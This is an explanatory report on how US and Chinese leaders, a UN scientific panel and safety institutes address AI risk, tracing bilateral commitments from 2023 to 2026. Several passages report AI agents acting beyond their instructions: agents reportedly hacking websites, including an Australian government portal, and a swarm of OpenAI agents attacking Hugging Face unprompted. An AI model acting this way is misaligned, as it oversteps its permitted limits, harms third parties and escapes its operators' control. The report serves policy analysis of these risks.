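# Leader-level talks between great powers on AI risk, compared with international scientific panels and safety institutes

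## The kinds of forum in which governments discuss AI risk

Governments discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in several kinds of forum. Presidents and prime ministers raise the subject at summits and leave officials to work out the details. Panels of scientists review published research and report to governments. Since 2023, some governments have also run safety institutes that test AI models. In 2026, the presidents of the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, a United Nations panel published its first report, and safety institutes tested frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

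When two rival states fear the same technology, who should talk to whom, and about what, depends a good deal on which danger they have in mind, because a state can do much more on its own about some dangers than about others.

### Four risks

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot reliably stop it. The worry has grown with agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves using a browser, a code editor or other software. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up, found no scientific guarantee that agents will obey instructions, and mounting evidence of cases where they already disobey. Some of those cases happened outside the laboratory. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government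 data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Chinese technology company Tencent admitted "unintended web-browsing behavior" by some agents but denied any deliberate targeting, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). A government can do a lot about this alone by regulating the laboratories on its own soil, but it cannot regulate laboratories abroad, whose agents can still reach its websites, as OpenAI's did in Australia.

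Misuse covers criminals or terrorists who use AI to do harm that they could not otherwise manage, from attacks on infrastructure to the making of a biological weapon. Here too most of the work is domestic: policing, and safeguards that developers build into their models. Foreign cooperation matters chiefly because of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The panel judged that developers of such models keep almost no ability to prevent misuse, because other people can retrain them for malicious purposes and nobody can recall a released copy. One careless release in any country therefore reaches every other. Rivals probably have less to disagree about here than anywhere else, since neither Washington nor Beijing gains when a private group acquires a pathogen. (Cybercrime is a less tidy case, because governments have sometimes tolerated hackers who attack only foreigners.)

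Military escalation could begin if a system misread a sensor, or if two automated systems responded to each other faster than officers could step in. A runaway agent might also get into the other side's power grid, which could look like an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thought it unclear how Beijing or Washington would reassure the other that it had not ordered such an intrusion. No state can fix this alone, because the danger depends on what the other side believes. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

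The remaining risk is that competition makes developers and governments less cautious. One that fears falling behind has a reason to cut its testing short, which gives its rivals the same reason. US President Donald Trump expressed this fear in November 2026, when he told CBS News that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to leave the country in "a deep second position", as Khaleej Times reported. Caution puts a state at a disadvantage unless its rival is cautious too, so cooperation is the only remedy, at least between states.

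How much talks can help with a race depends on what each government wants, which outsiders can only guess. If each would willingly hold back provided the other did, they need assurance, and a credible exchange of promises might be enough. If each would rather win than see both hold back, each would gain by breaking a bare promise, so only an agreement that lets each side detect a breach in time to respond would change their behaviour.

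### Who meets whom

Leader-level dialogue means talks between heads of state or government, the official talks they order, and the statements they approve. Each government usually publishes its own account of a meeting, called a readout, and the two readouts may differ on what was settled.

Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, and leader-level dialogue is the highest level of Track 1. Track 1.5 talks bring together private experts and officials, who often attend in a private capacity. Track 2 talks involve only private experts, such as academics, retired officers and company researchers. People generally speak more freely the further they are from Track 1, and their words commit their governments less. For example, a retired general can suggest a limit on autonomous weapons to see how the other side reacts, but if a serving general suggested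 it in official negotiations, the other side might treat it as an offer.

A scientific panel is a body of appointed experts that assesses published evidence for governments and has no power to make rules. The most relevant example is the UN panel, which is meant to give all governments the same facts. Its members include Americans and Chinese, but they serve as individuals and have promised to take no instructions from any government. The General Assembly resolution that created the panel limits its work to non-military matters, which leaves a large gap because it excludes the danger of military escalation.

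A safety institute is a government body that tests AI models and develops testing methods. Examples include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An institute's findings depend on what developers let it see. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observed that the law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share.

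Several other venues do not fit neatly into these categories, including the international AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and the standards bodies and industry forum that work alongside them. In July 2026 the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The UN panel called the existing venues, other than that dialogue, "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and suggested a UN platform as one promising remedy. As a UN body, the panel may be inclined to favour that solution, but its complaint has some substance. It cited a UN trade and development agency's count that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Talks between two presidents do not directly help those countries, though the results would affect them.

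### Three jobs

Arguments about these forums often conflate three jobs: establishing facts, testing systems and making commitments. The United Nations report *Governing AI for Humanity* separated the first and third, placing a scientific panel under "common understanding" and policy dialogue under "common ground". Testing deserves its own category, because knowing what AI systems can do in general does not establish what a particular new model can do.

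To see how the jobs fit together, suppose two governments wanted to agree to ban the release of any model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. They would need to know how far AI reduces the skill needed, and the UN panel lists the extent of this risk among the things researchers still understand poorly. Somebody would have to test each new model against an agreed threshold before its release, with enough access to trust the result. Both governments would also have to promise to block any model that failed, even if it belonged to their own leading company and a foreign competitor was about to overtake that company.

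A scientific panel can supply the general knowledge an agreement needs and a safety institute can run the tests, but only somebody who speaks for a state can make the promise. An agreement that lacks any of the three risks failing. Without the tests, for instance, neither government would know when its promise applied.

Commitments vary greatly in how much they restrict the states that make them. Some are confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines and the incident channel, which make misunderstanding less likely without limiting what either side may build. A limit on what a state or its companies may build or release is much more restrictive, and it raises the problem of verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping its word. A hotline needs little verification because callers can tell whether anyone answers.

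In practice, the forums' work overlaps. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the American and Chinese sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Leader-level talks would then include work that safety institutes do. The differences in the table below are therefore tendencies, though those in legal power are fairly firm.

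| | Leaders' talks | Scientific panels | Safety institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Heads of state or government, ministers, officials | Appointed experts; on the UN panel, 40 of them serving as individuals | Government scientists and engineers, working with developers |
| What they produce | Statements, readouts, hotlines, orders to officials, occasionally treaties | Public reports and shorter briefs | Test results, testing methods, advice to their own government |
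| Can they bind a state? | Legally, through a treaty; otherwise only politically | No | No |
| Do they see secret or company data? | Each side sees its own intelligence and need not share it | No; they work from published evidence | Some company data, mostly what developers choose to share |
| How fast do they act? | A decision can take a day, the details months | The UN panel took about three months over its first report and will report yearly, with briefs in between | Often within weeks for one model, if the developer grants access |
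| Do both the United States and China belong? | Yes | Experts from both sit on the UN panel, but do not represent their governments | The United States helped found the institutes' international network in 2024; China was not among the founders |

Leaders can commit a state, but most of what they announce after a summit is a political promise that a successor may drop. They also act less quickly than their announcements suggest. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on the incident channel in September 2026 but left its details for November. The UN panel is slower still. Its next annual report is due to inform a second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. Developers will have released many new models by then, which is presumably why the panel also plans to publish briefs as issues arise.

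### Where the computing power is

Whom to invite also depends on who could build a dangerous system. *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* (UN News, 2026) repeats the UN panel's statement that the United States accounts for 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China for 15%, which leaves 10% for the rest of the world. Computing power, or compute, is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI models. People often cite these figures to argue that a deal between the two governments would cover most of the field.

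The numbers come from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), who gathered public information on about 500 systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They included only systems that stood on a single campus, contained chips suited to training AI, and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time they began operating. For each system, the researchers added up the advertised maximum speed of all its chips, in arithmetical operations per second. They then totalled the systems by the country where they stood. The national shares are based on 470 systems and describe the position in March 2025.

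The 75% and 15% figures measure theoretical capacity, by location, in the machines the researchers could find. Pilz and colleagues estimated that their dataset covered only 10 to 20% of world capacity, although they believed the distribution was broadly representative. "Top 500" describes the dataset loosely, since it is a list of known large systems rather than a ranking of everything that exists. A machine's location also doesn't determine who uses it, because many of these systems are available remotely through cloud services.

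China's share is smaller when counted in other ways. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, with Chinese-made chips included in China's figure. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, also from Epoch AI, counts by ownership and gives a still lower figure, with Chinese companies holding just over 5% of the compute in leading AI chips at the end of 2025. That excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately estimated at roughly a third of China's total compute, with a very wide margin of error. These estimates are not independent checks on the 2025 dataset, because Epoch AI researchers also worked on it. Counted by location, the two countries together have between 80 and 90% of the total, and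 the United States has several times as much as China.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing could therefore reach most of the machines that companies use to train frontier models. It would do less about open-weight models already in circulation, since running a model takes far less compute than training one. It is harder to predict how the American lead affects the prospects for an agreement. A government well ahead may see no reason to accept limits, and one that is behind may suspect that limits would keep it there. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told reporters that Trump's confidence in the lead gave him more room to approve talks, but Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

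### Four positions and four questions

Some people would start with talks between leaders, arguing that only leaders can commit a state and order reluctant officials to cooperate. Others would start with a scientific panel, because they think governments cannot sensibly agree on limits while they disagree about the facts. A more modest proposal is to start with joint testing by safety institutes, whose staff can work on narrow technical problems even while their governments quarrel. Sceptics expect little from any of these forums because they think rivals will keep racing regardless of what they say to each other.

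Much of the disagreement is about four questions on which there is at least some evidence. Do rivals keep promises that nobody can check? Could one state verify that another was keeping an AI agreement, when so much of the work happens inside private companies and closed data centres? Would officials use an AI incident line early enough to matter, or would they wait until they knew what had happened and whom to blame? Did shared science come before political agreement in the arms control and environmental treaties that people cite as models?

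## What American and Chinese leaders have agreed on AI, 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and November 2026, American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at at least five summits, and their officials met about it at least twice in between. News reports often fail to distinguish between stronger and weaker commitments, which makes the results easy to overstate. If both governments publish a commitment in nearly the same words, their officials have almost certainly negotiated it, and either government would find it awkward to deny later. A commitment that appears in only one government's readout may be a real agreement that the other preferred not to advertise, or it may be wishful thinking. Spoken remarks are weaker evidence still, because a minister in a television interview can describe the same agreement in several ways, none of them approved by the other government.

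### Biden and Xi, 2023 and 2024

President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. China had cut off most senior military contacts in August 2022 in a dispute over Taiwan, and the decision to restore them drew more attention than anything about AI. The White House reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI, and to improve its safety, through talks between the two governments. The Chinese government also listed a dialogue on AI among the results, so both sides had made a written commitment, though only to talk. Press reports before the summit had predicted a pledge about AI in the command of nuclear weapons, but the leaders did not agree on one until a year later.

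The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. American officials told reporters in advance not to expect a joint statement, and said Washington would not negotiate over its controls on technology exports.

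Afterwards each side published its own account. Both described an exchange of views on the risks of AI, but the Americans added that they had raised concerns about China's misuse of the technology. The Chinese added that they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and that they wanted the UN to be the main venue for governing AI. Those additions probably explain why so little came of the meeting. The Americans wanted to discuss how AI might go wrong and to keep export controls out of it, while the Chinese regarded the controls as one of the main things wrong. No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025. (The two governments did get somewhere at the UN General Assembly, where in 2024 each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI.)

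Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House reported that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese readout contained the same point. They also called for care and responsibility in developing military AI, but that wording is too general to rule anything out.

The pledge on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them, and leaves out the sensors and software that would detect an attack. A president could therefore keep control of the decision while depending on machines for almost everything he knew about the attack. Neither government explained what would count as control. The pledge changed little for the United States, which had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to such a decision. China had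 made no comparable promise in public, so the pledge was a bigger change in its position.

### A fresh start under Trump

The official talks lapsed when Trump took office, and the two governments took up the subject again only when he visited Beijing in May 2026. Answering a question at a daily press briefing on 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date or agenda and did not say who would take part. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of comments by specialists in US-China technology relations, called the promise of the newly announced consultation channels uncertain.

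Two months later, the dialogue was still only a plan. Quartz (2026), citing a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources, reported that talks would take place in September and that Bessent, the Treasury secretary, would lead the American delegation. The governments had not yet settled the dates, participants or agenda. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) added that the meeting should come before Xi's visit to Washington, then planned for 24 September.

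Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who handles economic policy and trade negotiations for Xi, in New York on 20 September, and they discussed both AI and trade. *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier* (Lawder and Slodkowski, 2026) reported that the trade discussion included how to start up the Board of Trade, which the presidents had agreed on in May as a body for identifying tariff cuts. On AI, the United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of incidents that affect national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* similarly reported that the AI discussion covered the exchange of information on risks and early warnings of possible threats.

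China's commerce ministry then told a press conference that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, Roytburg reported. That omits the 2024 Geneva talks, unless the ministry was counting only from Trump's return to office. Treating New York as a new series makes some sense, because different parts of the two governments were now in charge. Security officials and diplomats had conducted the Geneva talks, whereas a Treasury secretary and a vice premier led those in New York. Both were far more senior than the officials who met in 2024, and so better placed to get a decision from a president. But they were also negotiating over tariffs, and neither commands military forces. A dialogue run from the Treasury seems better suited to incidents at AI companies than to the use of AI in war.

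### The two texts from Washington

Trump gave little sign beforehand that he wanted an agreement. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Roytburg reported that two days later, on the morning of his meeting with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", claimed that China did too, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Xi proposed in their meeting that the two sides continue their dialogue and guard together against malicious use of AI.

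The White House published its fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. China's list of outcomes followed on Saturday, on the website of the State Council, the country's cabinet, and in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. The table compares Xinhua's English wording with the fact sheet sentences quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

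| | White House fact sheet | Chinese list of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Date | "The next exchange will occur by November 2026" | "The next exchange will occur in November 2026" |
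| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Basis of the wider relationship | "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" | "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" |

The two governments' wording is almost identical except for the name of the technology. They would not have independently chosen phrases such as "risks and benefits related to", so their officials must have negotiated the passage and let each side use its preferred name. The dialogue and the incident channel are therefore the best documented of Trump and Xi's commitments on AI.

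The small differences matter less. The White House treated the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese government recorded an agreement to create it. Both called the November meeting the "next" exchange, which implies that New York counted as an earlier one. A meeting in October would have met a deadline of "by November" but not one of "in November". On the wider relationship, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) had based "strategic stability" on fairness and reciprocity alone in May. By September the basis also included "respect", a word Chinese diplomats favour, which the negotiators seem to have added over the summer.

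The White House claimed that the presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general, and Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The reply neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed, and the Chinese government kept to "AI" in its own list. Both terms refer to the same technology here, so the difference probably does not affect what the dialogue or the channel covers.

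A harder problem is that the shared wording commits the two governments to little. Officials who meet to "exchange views" have no instruction to negotiate limits, or even to produce a report. The governments did not say which ministries would take part or how often they would meet. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to raise through the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Nobody had published a definition of such an incident, so an American laboratory that lost control of an AI agent for an hour might or might not have to report it.

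The same governments were much more exact about trade. Each would cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and, according to the White House, China planned to buy 10 million metric tons or more of American coal in each of the next two years. The first readouts from Shenzhen two months later still gave no starting date for the tariff cuts. Even so, the contrast suggests that the governments were vague about AI either by choice or because officials had only begun to work on it. The second explanation is quite believable after a single discussion in New York.

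Below the eight numbered items in its statement, the Chinese government reported that the two militaries had also agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". It did not connect this commitment to AI, but if an AI system set off a military emergency, officers might well use these arrangements before anybody tried the incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described the Chinese statement as light on details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research institute in Beijing, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management looked like an attempt to make the new stability outlast the two leaders' personal friendship.

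### Shenzhen and the second pledge on human control

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Nine days earlier, in a prepared speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. Its purpose, he said, was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Besides the exchange of testing methods, he expected the two sides to share practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A prepared speech is better evidence of American policy than an interview, but these were expectations that only the American side had stated.

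China published the first written account of the meeting. It described the talks as positive and constructive, and said the two sides would draw up an action plan for their relationship and cooperate more on AI and drug control, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The United States had not yet published its own account when that article appeared. The statement about AI cooperation adds very little to what the Chinese government had already put in writing in September.

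The claim that attracted attention came a day later, from Bessent. He told the television channel CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had reached an agreement about military AI, and counted it among the main achievements of the trip. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him at enough length to show that he described the agreement in several ways, which do not mean the same thing:

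- People "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

Taken literally, his opening version is very broad. It would cover a drone choosing between two targets, and perhaps software that decides which lorry carries the ammunition. The ban on autonomy is limited to major actions, but it could still apply to each use of force within them. His last version is much narrower because it covers only the launch. A general could satisfy it by ordering an offensive, then leave every later choice of target to machines. Since no army is known to let software start a war by itself, a pledge in that form would require either side to give up almost nothing at present.

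In the Lima pledge, Biden and Xi named a single decision and said that humans must control it. Bessent's versions also cover conventional warfare, where armed forces are much more likely to use AI in large quantities, but they use the weaker word "involved". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision, though few people would say that he controls it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that unless somebody defines which decisions humans must make, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

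VOA also reported that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. The Straits Times's coverage fits this. Its summary of the Chinese readout includes cooperation on AI but nothing about military decisions, and its report of the pledge rests entirely on Bessent's interview. This evidence is not conclusive, because the summary is only one sentence long and VOA did not list the statements it had examined. Still, VOA is funded by the American government and had no obvious motive to understate an American achievement. The pledge is best treated as one minister's spoken account of what two presidents said to each other, with no text that either government could hold the other to. The account may be accurate. Xi had publicly called for human control of AI two months earlier, and China had already accepted the principle for nuclear weapons, so it is plausible that he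 agreed.

On the day of Bessent's interview, Trump told reporters at the White House that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi had therefore agreed to "do some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This differed sharply from his September post about the Department of Justice. As worded, the announcement meant that the two presidents would agree on something later. Trump did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them, or how they would apply in each country. He may have been referring to the pledge that Bessent had described, to the testing methods in Bessent's speech, or to something else.

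Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen. KJZZ reported only an agreement to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, though the meeting might have been a chance to extend the Lima pledge to Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal.

### Whether the dialogue met in November

Both governments had promised in writing to hold the dialogue's next exchange by the end of November. The reports from Shenzhen in The Straits Times, KJZZ and VOA describe no separate session and name no heads of delegation. This is weak evidence that no such session took place, because a meeting of officials could easily escape notice at a summit dominated by chip controls and a spying scandal. The governments may also regard the presidents' own conversation as the promised exchange. In September, The Korea Times had interpreted the November date as an apparent reference to the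 expected meeting between Trump and Xi.

Who will lead each side is also a matter of inference, because neither government named a permanent head of delegation in the September texts. Bessent led for the United States in New York, sat beside Trump in Shenzhen with Secretary of State Marco Rubio, and did most of the public explaining before and after. He Lifeng was his counterpart in September and would be the natural choice again. It would matter whether the regular work went to trade negotiators or to people who understand how to test a model.

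As of late November 2026, the presidents next expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would be their fourth meeting that year. They still had to define the joint guardrails, set the rules for the channel, and draw up the action plan promised in the Chinese readout.

### The commitments compared

In the table, "staffed" means the governments have named the people or offices responsible for carrying out a commitment, and "checkable" means the other side could tell if a government failed to keep it.

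| Commitment | In writing? | Defined? | Staffed? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI (Woodside, November 2023) | Yes, by both sides | Subject only: the risks and safety of AI | Yes, for the one round in Geneva | Yes; a meeting either happens or does not |
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima, November 2024) | Yes, by both sides | Partly; the decision is clear, "control" is not | No | No; neither side offered a means of checking |
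| AI Dialogue, or Super Intelligence Dialogue (Washington, September 2026) | Yes, by both sides in nearly the same words | Only as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" | Partly; Bessent and He met in New York, but the texts name nobody | Yes, as to whether it meets |
| Incident channel (Washington, September 2026) | Yes, by both sides in nearly the same words | No; "incident" has no published definition | No office named | Partly; a caller knows if nobody answers, but not if the other side has kept an incident quiet |
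| Memorandum on military crisis communication (Washington, September 2026) | Yes, in the Chinese text, as something still to be concluded | No published terms | By the two militaries, with no office named | Yes, as to whether they sign it |
| More cooperation on AI (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Yes, in the Chinese readout | No | No | No |
| Human involvement in major military actions (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Apparently not; Bessent described it in an interview | No; his versions differ | No | No |
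| "Joint guardrails" (announced after Shenzhen, November 2026) | No; Trump announced them to reporters | No | No | Nothing to check yet |

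## The case for starting with the leaders

People who would start with the leaders can concede that the presidents have agreed on very little so far, because their case rests on what leaders have the power to do. Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made this case in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), a month before Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside. They wanted the two presidents to talk privately about how each assessed the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses of AI, and how it stopped its companies from exporting risks. The presidents would then create an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists, modeled on Track 2 talks, to inform their next round. Formal negotiations between governments would come later, and eventually an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy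 Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

Kissinger and Allison expected calls for a pause in AI, or for a world body to control it, to fail, because no great power has ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use against it. They had in mind failures of nuclear diplomacy such as the 1946 US proposal that a UN authority own all atomic weapons, which the Soviet Union refused. But the superpowers did manage to limit particular dangers that frightened them both, including accidents and the spread of the bomb to other countries.

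Kissinger had been more pessimistic in 2019, when he told an audience at MIT that "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons", according to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019). The later article doesn't really address this problem. Two presidents can easily talk in private, but each would rather hide the details that would make the talk useful.

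### What the company heads asked for in September 2026

Three years later, the heads of two leading AI companies were also asking rival governments to cooperate. Dario Amodei, who runs the American company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for developers to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to.

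Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Talks with China come last, so he only partly supports starting with leaders, though he added that the steps need not happen strictly in order. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. A president has little to offer a rival until someone can confirm what American companies are doing.

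On 23 September, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, addressed a UN Security Council session that France had convened. A European diplomat told Reuters that the key question was whether algorithms reacting to each other might one day trigger a war, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*.

Amodei proposed to the Council that governments start with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons or allowing others to do so. They would then build systems for assessing frontier models and verifying each other's commitments, and after that a global system for alerting countries to serious incidents. Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* reported that he also wanted common global standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse.

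The first step is easy if it only bars governments from using AI to develop biological weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members, including the United States and China, to develop them by any means. A duty not to allow anyone to use AI for this purpose would be harder to meet, because governments might have to decide which models their companies could release. They would need tests to decide this, so the second step would have to begin almost at once. Washington and Beijing went straight to a small version of the last step, publishing their agreement on an incident channel within three days of the session.

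Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes him as saying that countries "who compete and don't always like each other very much" had cooperated over powerful new technologies before. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its own development in the past and would do so again. Roytburg noted that this undercuts the industry's usual claim that it cannot escape the race. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN scientific panel, likewise told the Council that the race was "the product of choices", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. If they are right, companies could do some of the slowing without waiting for a summit.

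The American government was unenthusiastic. The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said "You cannot govern technology you do not understand" and wanted the Council to concentrate on sharing best practices. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Washington had proposed a notification system to China only days earlier, so it seems to have objected more to global bodies than to talks themselves.

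The companies have their own interests here. Roytburg pointed out that well-funded developers could most easily meet extensive testing and verification requirements, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both sell closed models. That is a reason to examine who would gain from the rules, but it doesn't make the warnings false.

### Orders that only a leader can give

Some of the most dangerous uses of AI would be in armed forces and intelligence services, which answer to the head of state. No scientist, company or technology ministry can order them to stop. An agreement that covers them therefore needs the leaders' consent.

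This is hard to dispute, but it shows only that leaders must agree at some point, which could be after scientists and officials have done the groundwork. Kissinger and Allison argued for starting with leaders because they thought AI was advancing too fast for lengthy negotiations, and that restraints had to come before countries built AI into their security. That seems right for weapons and early-warning systems, since officers will resist giving up software once their plans depend on it.

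This argument is less convincing for frontier models because private companies build them. Kissinger and Allison themselves stressed this difference from nuclear weapons. An American president does not command these companies, so he might need Congress to pass a law to keep a promise to slow AI down. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Xi can probably get Chinese companies to comply more easily, so identical promises from the two presidents might not be equally reliable.

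An American treaty also needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In an interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a "non-starter" for that reason. Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, which wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government. He expects Trump to deal directly with Xi after an AI disaster with a large death toll, and he gave the example of a month-long power cut that killed two million people. Harris and his brother Edouard want the means of enforcing such a deal to be ready beforehand. The two presidents could act faster than the Senate, but they would negotiate in a panic, and without a treaty their successors could drop the deal.

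### Two countries with most of the compute

Kissinger and Allison wrote that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. If those models also pose most of the danger, a deal between the two governments would cover most of it, and far fewer parties would need persuading than at the UN.

The United States and China do have most of the world's compute; The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article, puts the European Union's share at only about 5%. The premise about danger is weaker, because a model can do harm far from the data centre where it was trained, particularly if its developer has published the weights. Kissinger and Allison themselves called the opportunity a "narrow window", which suggests they did not expect it to last.

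Third countries may also object to rules that two powers have written for them. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked, the safeguards on closed American models prevented his team from using them for defence. The team used an open model from China instead. If Washington and Beijing agreed to restrict open models, they could take a useful defence away from everyone else. Pakistan warned the Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched with 29 countries in July 2026 and promoted to the developing world as a way to share AI. A deal with Trump that shut those countries out would therefore hurt Xi politically.

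Washington and Moscow faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons and largely overcame it. Both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading, and Kissinger and Allison counted 186 countries that had pledged not to build one. But most of those countries had little use for a nuclear weapon, whereas nearly every government wants AI for its hospitals, factories and armed forces. A two-power deal limited to training the largest models would be easier for other countries to accept, because few of them could train one.

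### Bargains across subjects

Negotiators who are allowed to discuss only AI can run out of things to exchange. China's leaders want the United States to loosen its controls on advanced chips, which Roytburg described as one of Xi's main requests in September, while the American side wants to know more about Chinese AI incidents. Leaders can make bargains that AI specialists cannot, because a president has the authority to offer chips or tariff cuts.

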